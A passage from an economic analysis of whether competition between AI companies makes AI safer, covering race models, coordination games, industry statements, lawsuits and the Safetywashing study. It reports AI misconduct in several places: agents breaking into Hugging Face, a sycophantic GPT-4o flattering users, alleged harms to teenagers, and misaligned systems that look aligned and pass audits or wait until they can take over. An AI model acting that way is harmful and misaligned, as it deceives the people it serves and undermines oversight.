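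If each company's haste instead did $120m of damage, its own owners would bear $12m, more than the $10m they stood to gain, so every company would keep its reviews without any agreement. If the original $20m were spread across the owners of 10,000 companies, each company's share would be only $2,000, and no company would hesitate to drop its reviews. Critch's mechanism is therefore most plausible when a great many companies each do a little of the damage, and Christiano's objection is strongest when a few large companies could each see themselves causing a disaster.

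Another participant in the discussion made a similar point about governments. The United States, its allies and China account for roughly two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry. They are few enough to negotiate, they can coerce the companies on their territory, and honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that everyone was about to die. Critch was less confident. His personal estimate was a 10% or higher chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and a chance of about 3% or less that a single system would take over the world.

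Christiano shows that competition alone does not produce the ending of Critch's story. The companies' owners need air and water too, so the story's ending also requires their AI systems to have failed or ignored them. Critch shows that AI systems can serve their owners well and still leave all of them worse off, as happens with pollution even without AI. Neither settles how large that loss could become before governments stepped in.

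Christiano and Critch agreed that technology companies would try hard to make their systems do what the companies wanted. Christiano thought the companies might fail. Critch thought that, because so much effort was going into that problem, an additional researcher could do more good by working on how companies and countries might reach agreements.

Christiano's objection also offers little to people who own nothing. A company aligned with its shareholders protects a stranger only if the shareholders want it to. He pointed out that taxes already move a great deal of wealth from people who save to people who don't, but that protection comes from governments, not from companies' need to sell.

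### When the victim is not the customer

Bengio and colleagues include market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI's risks. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. If a thousand people each lose a little, few of them will complain. If the harm appears years later, the company has already made its sales. If nobody can tell which product was responsible, buyers don't know which one to avoid. Any of these can leave both customers and outsiders unprotected.

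Korinek and Balwit's example is an AI system that people use to create intimate images of someone without her consent. The harm can fall on one identifiable person, who may learn of the image within hours and know which product made it. But she isn't the customer, and the person who asked for the image got what he wanted. In their terms, the system was directly aligned. The cost of developing the product does not include the psychological and social harm to the victim.

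Better information for buyers would therefore do little for her. It could help a customer avoid a product that leaks private data, but it might also help someone who wants to humiliate an acquaintance find the most suitable tool. A public scandal, a lawsuit, or customers who refuse to deal with the company on principle could give it a reason to act. Bengio and colleagues say that companies' incentives may be insufficient, but do not estimate how far their spending on safety falls short.

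### When outside help replaces the company's own

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, an essay from September 2026, argues that charities and researchers may be wasting their money if they do safety work that companies would pay for anyway. A company invests in safety to protect its brand and avoid lawsuits and regulation. It stops when another dollar spent on safety would bring in no more than another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If an outsider does some of the safety work, the company can do less and still reach the same level of safety.

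In the earlier $400m example, the company buys two shared measures and leaves $100m of harm. If a charity pays $20m for the first measure, the company buys only the second, so the harm is still $100m and the charity has in effect given the company $20m. If the charity instead waited until the company had bought both, it could pay for the third and prevent $50m of harm. If some measures protected only outsiders, the first $20m the charity spent on them would prevent $150m of harm, because the company would never have bought any of them.

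The company's own contribution looks even smaller when safety spending is compared, as in the essay, with spending on capabilities. Suppose every dollar the company spent on capabilities brought in $2. It would then want at least $40m back from each $20m safety measure. Customers would pay $50m for the first measure but only $25m for the second, so the company would stop after the first.

However, as well as replacing the company's own work, outside research can lower the cost of a measure enough that the company buys it when it would otherwise have declined. The essay's argument applies best to work that the company would soon have done itself at about the same cost. The essay makes exceptions for research aimed at catastrophic risks, and for staff who care about safety and do a better job than the company's commercial interests require.

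According to the essay, this displacement has not mattered much so far, because companies had little commercial reason to work on the most serious risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the author believes the incident gave companies a much stronger incentive to invest in safety and security. If so, outsiders should now expect more of their work to duplicate what companies would do anyway.

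The essay then compares society's response to a thermostat. Alarming incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the danger, so they put more effort into safety. Incidents then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort declines. On this reasoning, safety work that prevents visible incidents may achieve little in the long run, and could even do slight harm by delaying regulation or a treaty. The essay would welcome more warning signs and recommends funding policy advocacy and research on verifying treaties, though it accepts that technology companies might respond with more lobbying.

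This second argument is weaker than the first. The warnings come from incidents that have victims, including outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. The thermostat also responds only to what people can see, so it would not react to an AI system that behaved well until it could take over, as the author acknowledges. Both arguments rest on simplified models, with no figures on how much companies cut their own safety work when outsiders do similar work.

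### If only developers and customers were at risk

The simplest form of the case is that there would be little reason to expect competition to make AI less safe if AI threatened only its developers and their customers. If we remove the outsiders from the $400m example, $100m of expected harm remains, all of it to customers. The company still buys two measures, which is now also the best number for society. A rival that skipped a worthwhile measure would lose sales, much as the careless firm does in Shavell's heater market.

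Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety and charge extra for it, but customers don't always want as much safety as experts would recommend. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of its buyers took them. A company that leaves out a feature its customers have turned down is still giving them what they want, even if the customers have misjudged the risk.

The simple version of the argument depends on customers knowing the risks and developers refusing to endanger themselves to win. A company in a close race might knowingly accept more risk to itself to keep up, and competition could then make AI more dangerous even if nobody else were exposed.

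## The case that competition adds to the danger

Several economists argue that competition between AI companies creates danger that the companies themselves would rather avoid. This is a stronger claim than saying that a market fails to remove a danger to outsiders when companies ignore harm to them. The economists' argument would hold even if a catastrophe hurt only the companies.

Competition may add to the danger for two reasons. A catastrophe at one company could ruin its competitors too, so a company that takes a risk counts only its own part of the expected loss. The first company to reach powerful AI may also win a lasting lead, which gives each company a reason to hurry.

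A prize for coming first can deter a company from buying measures it would otherwise buy, as the $400m example shows. Without rivals, the company buys two shared measures at $20m each and leaves $100m of expected harm. Suppose instead that the first company to release wins $4bn, and that each measure delays release enough to lower the company's chance of winning by one percentage point. That is an expected loss of $40m, which raises the total cost of each measure to $60m. Customers will pay only $50m for the first one, so the company buys neither, and all $400m of harm remains. Yet if every competitor took the same two measures, the delays would leave everyone's chances unchanged.

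### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms means a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

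The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the danger is so great that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. The firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

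In a hypothetical example, five equal firms compete for AGI, which is worth $100bn to the winner if it goes well and costs every firm $100bn if it causes a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 60%. On average, the winner loses $20bn and each of the other firms loses $60bn. A firm that stays in the race has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects to lose $52bn. If it dropped out and the chance of catastrophe stayed the same, it would expect to lose $60bn, so it would leave only if its departure reduced that chance below 52%. All five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

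In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number. According to UChicago News, extra resources may make development safer when there are only a few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make development less safe in a concentrated industry.

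### When rivals can restrain each other

The firms in that model would like to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when firms could do so without a government. In their model, two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within the level that safety knowledge has reached. If it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

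Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither firm could improve on by changing course alone. Pacing here means that two level firms advance only as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on how likely a disaster is once the firms have gone past the safe level:

- When the risk is low, both firms race.
- When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what each firm expects of the other can decide between them.
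- When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is.

When a firm is level with a racing rival, stopping reduces its profits without reducing the danger, because the rival's system is just as dangerous. A firm with a lead can reduce the danger by waiting, because its system determines how great the danger is. If disaster is likely enough, the leader will wait even while its rival is catching up, so the firms won't race permanently when the risk is high.

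In the simplest version of the model, exceeding the safe level carries a fixed yearly risk of disaster. Two equally advanced firms jointly prefer pacing to racing only if that risk is greater than roughly the extra yearly profit growth from racing. For example, suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, so that pacing raises profits by 10%. The firms then prefer pacing only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above roughly 10%.

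At a yearly risk of 5%, these two firms would race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to, so rivalry isn't the cause. The firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also counted society's losses would find it easier to pace.

Faster safety progress and greater patience among firms both favour pacing, but the racing equilibrium can still exist even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

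Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use systems internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their model between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm can use the delay to build a lead before its rival notices and responds, and a longer delay allows a bigger lead. This version assumes that a system creates no risk until its owner deploys it, which probably understates the problem. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a research system that OpenAI had never released.

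### How much each force contributes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the two forces. The model follows three companies from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, keeps 5% for safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all three. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, which makes up half of what the industry has at stake.

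Gan compares a race among three companies with a common rule that makes them all put the same share of their computing power into capability research, set to maximise their combined value. In the race, the companies put in 50%, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in only 0.06%, finish in 69 months and face a 5.8% chance of catastrophe.

Delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates with time, although it also means more months spent with dangerous systems. A company will accept another month of delay if that month reduces the total hazard by enough. The hazard here is the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs, added up over the whole period. The required reduction is:

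- under the common rule: *r*
- for a racing company: *N × (r + κ(N − 1)π/N)*

*N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, 0.25%. *κ* (kappa), about 0.075, measures how much each month's lead improves a company's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the total stake, 0.5. The part of the formula containing *κ* comes to 2.5%, and adding *r* means a racing company gains 2.75% from each month it saves. The formula multiplies this gain by three because a company's speed endangers all three companies' profits, but the company counts only its own. A racing company will wait another month only if doing so would cut the hazard by at least about 8.3%, which is 33 times the cut the common rule requires.

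The table shows the required reduction, and the resulting chance of catastrophe, with each force present or absent.

| | Company counts a third of the hazard it adds | Company counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving early helps win the prize | 8.3% (catastrophe: 75%) | 2.75% (catastrophe: 33%) |
| Arriving early makes no difference | 0.75% (catastrophe: 12%) | 0.25% (catastrophe: 6%) |

If we remove the prize for speed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. That closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, so the prize seems to explain 91% of the gap. If we instead make each company count all of its hazard first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards closes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other's effects, so removing either one first also removes the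 extra risk they create together. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains about 65% of the gap.

That proportion also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe in the race and 3.8% under a common rule. The prize then accounts for 69% of the gap between them if we remove it first and 20% if we remove it second, for an average of 44%.

In the main version of the model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing companies to 81% with four. Extra safety work does little to lower the risk because the companies respond by racing faster. If each had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the racing companies would raise the share for capability research to 75% and still face a 53.6% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would lower the chance to 4.1%.

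One careful company can't lower the risk much alone. If it slows to the common pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, according to UChicago News. In their model, rivals slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what companies would keep anyway, rivals may react to a little restraint by speeding up.

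More surprisingly, the companies in Gan's model would slow to the common pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. Every discovery would then advance all three equally, so nobody could get ahead. Each gain in speed would also add more risk. When findings are private, a company's extra research brings its own arrival forward by the full amount and adds danger from one system out of three. When findings are shared, the same research adds as much danger but brings arrival forward by only a third as much. In practice, companies would publish late or hold things back, and foreign rivals would read what they published. The catastrophe in the model is also a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out the help that publication might give to criminals.

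Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes racing companies spend 50% on research. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed to make companies race that fast, but it can't show that real companies race. No value of *κ* produces that 50% if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. If safety knowledge didn't improve with time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

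The common rule also serves only the companies. Gan leaves out how consumers would benefit from faster progress and what people outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points.

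A winner could lose everything earned in the game, and the chance of this grew with the proportion of the winner's choices that were Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction. In a further, unplanned analysis, they found that players responded to each other. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

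Falling behind mattered too, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis did not account for players' first choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

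Every player in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition without a comparison group of solo developers. The players also endangered only their own winnings, so the experiment tests the attraction of a prize but not how people behave when part of the danger falls on someone else.

### What the companies say

People inside AI companies describe much the same pressure. In July 2026, about 1,200 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

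The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories' published comments also differed. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

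In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can worsen the risks of AI, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He was persuaded because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

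Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Amodei thinks the limits on speed need coordination. He believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that delays the companies by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

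These statements are evidence of what insiders believe, but insiders also have an interest in common rules. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who think government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that calls for regulation may have motives other than public spirit, since rules that bind everyone also relieve a firm of the pressure to keep up. In the race models, a company that wants rules to restrain both itself and its rivals may be sincere as well as self-interested.

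The financial pressure is large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Investors will expect them to keep improving their models in return. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years.

Still, companies can show some restraint despite competition. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers a training delay that Amodei disclosed in November. Amodei's essay of that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. It also explains how he thinks a "race to the top" works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them,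 and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Customers sometimes have a similar effect.

This force comes mainly from employees, so it could in principle support measures that protect only outsiders and that no customer would pay for. But it depends on companies needing those employees, and by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's own code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei also concedes that a careful company has more influence when it leads the field, and that its lead speeds everyone up.

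### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Promises to stop are therefore unreliable, because each side gains by breaking them. Aschenbrenner, who expects commercial pressure to promote alignment, argued in 2024 that an arms-control treaty for superintelligence would be unstable for a similar reason.

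*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this. In its scenario, two sides can each build superintelligent AI or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it takes something from the loser; if it doesn't, both sides suffer a catastrophe. The table applies the essay's assumptions to invented values: 100 for winning, −100 for losing and −900 for catastrophe. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. The columns show one side's average result for two probabilities that the winner loses control.

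| | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 50 | −100 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| Only the other side builds | −140 | −260 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whether the other pauses (50 against 0) or builds (−45 against −140). At 20%, a side that expects the other to pause will also want to pause, since building alone would bring −100. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Both sides prefer to pause together, so each needs only to be confident that the other will pause.

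Leaders should become willing to pause if others do when the chance of losing control reaches *W/(W + D)*, where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. If *W* is 100 and *D* is 900, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more. Leaders with such estimates should therefore be willing to pause if others do, provided they consider catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

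A commenter on the essay suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which would make winning far more valuable. If winning were worth 900, the threshold would be 50%.

Both sides also have to believe the danger is high. If one side puts the chance at 20% and the other at 5%, the second will build whatever the first does. The first, knowing this, will build too, because −180 is better than −260. A single competitor that thinks the danger is low can therefore start a race that everyone else considers reckless.

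Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for both kinds of game. At low risk both firms race, and at intermediate risk they can settle on either racing or pacing, much as in a stag hunt. Gan's model is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would gain by speeding up again after agreeing to the common pace. A company in Gan's model can speed up a little and add only a little danger, whereas in the stag-hunt essay, breaking a pause creates the entire danger at once. Gan's companies also fix their research shares in advance, so none can respond if another cheats.

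Much therefore depends on whether companies can see and respond to what the others do. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". In a stag hunt, the company would follow through out of self-interest, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would be tempted to resume as soon as its rivals had stopped.

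### A race for a prize and an ordinary market

The economist Tyler Cowen sees less cause for alarm. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), he argues that the heads of AI companies are sincere about safety but worry even more that someone else will win. Each believes it would be best for the world if his own company came first. Cowen would like all the leading companies to roughly tie for first place, in a market that "remains highly competitive". He sees the CEOs' behaviour as standard competition with unusually high stakes, and advises watching the companies' spending on computing power, which was still rising despite talk of a pause.

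That spending shows the companies had not slowed down, but they may still have been sincere, since a company that wanted everyone to slow would keep investing until the others agreed. If Cowen is right about the leaders' motives, the race may be harder to stop than the financial incentives suggest. A chief executive who fears what a rival would do with powerful AI has a reason to hurry even if there's no money in winning.

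In the race models, a close field seems to add to the danger, but the danger also depends on how much a company gains by arriving first. The winner may take a lasting lead, or no lead may last because customers can switch to the next good model. In Gan's model, three exactly level companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and halving the advantage of early arrival reduces it to 49%. Cowen's tie would make AI safer to the extent that companies expected it in advance and stopped believing that a few months could decide everything. It would also avoid giving one company great power over everyone else, a danger that Gan's model leaves out.

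Ordinary product competition can therefore make AI safer, while a race makes it more dangerous. In Tsoy's model, a firm bears the losses from its own accidents and wins no prize for arriving first. In the race models, a catastrophe hurts every competitor, whoever caused it. A careful company then gains no advantage over a careless one, and it may lose the prize because it spent time on safety.

Competition can lead a company to fix one risk and neglect another. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant while training a much more powerful successor. If the assistant deletes customers' files, they will switch to a competitor, so the company has a reason to fix it. If the successor escapes human control, competitors may suffer just as much as the company does, so competition gives it no extra reason to look for the flaw that would allow this. Competition also gives it a strong reason not to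 spend three months looking, because competitors could get ahead in that time.

Some tests would catch both flaws, and whether the company buys them depends on the size of the prize. In the example with a $4bn prize, the company bought no shared measures because each cost $60m including delay. With a $2bn prize, the same delay would cost $20m, bringing the total for each measure to $40m. Customers will pay $50m for the first measure, so the company would buy it, and the combined expected harm to customers and outsiders would fall from $400m to $200m.

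## Whether buyers can tell a safe model from one that looks safe

In the $400m example, customers offer $50m for the first safety measure because they know exactly how much harm it will prevent. If they noticed only half the harm, they would offer $25m for the first measure and $12.5m for the second. The company would then buy one measure instead of two and leave $200m of harm. If customers noticed less than 40%, the company would buy nothing.

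Hidden information can also drive good products out of a market, as the economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are "lemons", or cars with hidden faults. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Owners know which kind they have but buyers can't tell, so buyers offer no more than the average value, $7,000, and the owners of good cars refuse to sell. Once buyers realise that only lemons are left, they lower their offers to $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though a sale at $9,000 would benefit both buyer and owner.

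An AI company, unlike the owner of a used car, decides how safe to make its product. If buyers can't tell a safer model from a less safe one, the company has little reason to spend money on safety, as with Shavell's water heaters. The company may also be unsure how safe its own model is. A dealer can offer a warranty on an engine he knows to be sound, but a company can't honestly guarantee safety it doesn't know how to measure. However, a dealer sells each used car once, while an AI company sells the same model to millions of people, any of whom can discover a fault and warn the rest.

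### Good enough to sell

In his exchange with Critch about the production web, Christiano argued that for many purposes people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, kept the board content and passed the best audits humans could follow. Developers might therefore stop gaining sales from further alignment work before their systems were aligned enough to be safe.

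Suppose the company in the $400m example could spend $5m on training that made its product look as safe as the first measure would make it. Customers would still pay $50m, so the company would gain $45m, compared with $30m from the first measure, and all $400m of harm would remain. The company could choose the cheaper method in good faith if it judged its models by the same signs as its customers did.

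David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the 2020 research agenda, argues that companies would deploy dangerous AI systems even if everybody knew the risks. He agrees with optimists that nobody will want to deploy a system that fails to do what its owner wants, but only up to a level of alignment he calls "good enough". Beyond that level, the owner benefits from deploying the system even though it still carries some risk of human extinction, because the owner counts only its own small share of that loss. Krueger expects researchers to find methods that are good enough for owners before they find methods that are safe enough for everyone, and many companies would deploy dangerous systems during the interval.

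For example, suppose a company would gain $10bn by deploying a system, and that a catastrophe would cost the company $100bn and the world $10 trillion. The company will deploy once the chance of catastrophe falls below 10%. If the $10bn is also the whole benefit to society, society should wait until the chance is below 0.1%. If research halved the risk every year, the company would deploy more than six years too early. If the system also looked half as risky as it was, the company would deploy it at a real risk of up to 20%.

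Executives who feared for their own lives would value the loss more highly and wait longer. But to wait as long as society wanted, they would have to value their own loss as highly as everyone else's combined. Aschenbrenner would expect public and government pressure to hold them back, but people would have to recognise the danger in time.

### A version of ChatGPT that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it was too sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

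Training on customers' feedback probably contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score their responses, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

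The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

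The company finished the release on a Friday and monitored how people used the model. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release if there are problems in the model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

Customers' approval therefore encouraged the fault in both training and the trial. This differs from Akerlof's problem, because users could see the behaviour that OpenAI later judged harmful, and many liked it. Still, the company noticed the fault within a weekend and withdrew the version, even though it had done well in its trial. A model that flattered people a little less might have passed the same review and stayed in use.

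The review also found evidence against the expectation that companies protect their customers more carefully than outsiders. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whose victims are often outsiders. OpenAI did check answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track overall progress.

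### What the states allege

Nine American states sued OpenAI between June and October 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. California's later suit was over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026), Florida, the first state to sue, claims that the company knowingly released and aggressively marketed the chatbot while concealing serious risks, and that it suppressed internal safety warnings.

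Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. OpenAI described the sycophancy of April 2025 as an unintended result of training, so the two sides disagree about motive as well as harm.

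OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system is perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. According to company figures in Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity.

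The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, OpenAI was like a car seller who knows about a fault and tells buyers that the car is sound. The problem is worse when the users are children, because the parent who permits the product doesn't take part in the conversations. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

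According to the suits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, so the alleged harms have not driven most customers away. The harms may be rare, customers may not know about them, or people may find the product useful enough to accept the risk. OpenAI's averages can't show which explanation is right, because a product that is harmless to a typical teenager who uses it for 15 minutes can be dangerous to one who talks to it all night.

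States have already used the same kind of law to win protections that customers had not won on their own. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18bn settlement with nearly every state. Levy reports that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

### Which safety properties come with better products

Buyers would have less need to judge safety if it improved automatically as products became more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using 26 chat models. It statistically combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, into one capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results between the models.

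The researchers then compared this score with results on tests that people describe as measuring safety. They used a rank correlation, which is 100% if the more capable of any two models is always the safer one, −100% if it is always the less safe one, and near zero if capability does not predict safety. They treated correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
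|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harming others in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

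The first three properties mostly improved as models became more capable, so companies had a commercial reason to supply them even without considering safety. The last two became worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that a test of what a model knows about ethics may measure its ability, while a test of how it tends to behave may measure something separate from ability. They warn against relying on this distinction without checking each test.

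The result for sycophancy fits the GPT-4o episode, but training on human feedback may not fully explain it. The researchers found almost the same correlation, −66%, among base models, which developers had not yet trained to chat.

A buyer who compares published scores can easily mistake capability for safety. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In the first part of the test, the text leaves the answer open, so a biased model may answer with a stereotype. In the second part, the text settles the answer, so the model mainly needs to read well. Scores on the first part have a −37% correlation with capability, compared with 77% for the second. According to the paper, Google DeepMind has nevertheless used the second part as a measure of safety.

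Tests of a model's calibration can mislead in the same way. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose model A gives every answer with 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while model B gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. B is perfectly calibrated and A is overconfident, even though A is right more often.

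One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages it over all the answers. Lower is better. In this example, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.24, so A gets the better score despite being overconfident, because it is more accurate. Across real chat models, the researchers found a 96% correlation between accuracy and good Brier scores on a test of general knowledge. For a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation was only 20%.

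These results show that, for the models of 2024, several kinds of safety would not have improved automatically as products became more capable, so somebody would have had to notice them and pay for them separately. The correlations don't show that a trade-off is unavoidable, and a developer can work on sycophancy directly.

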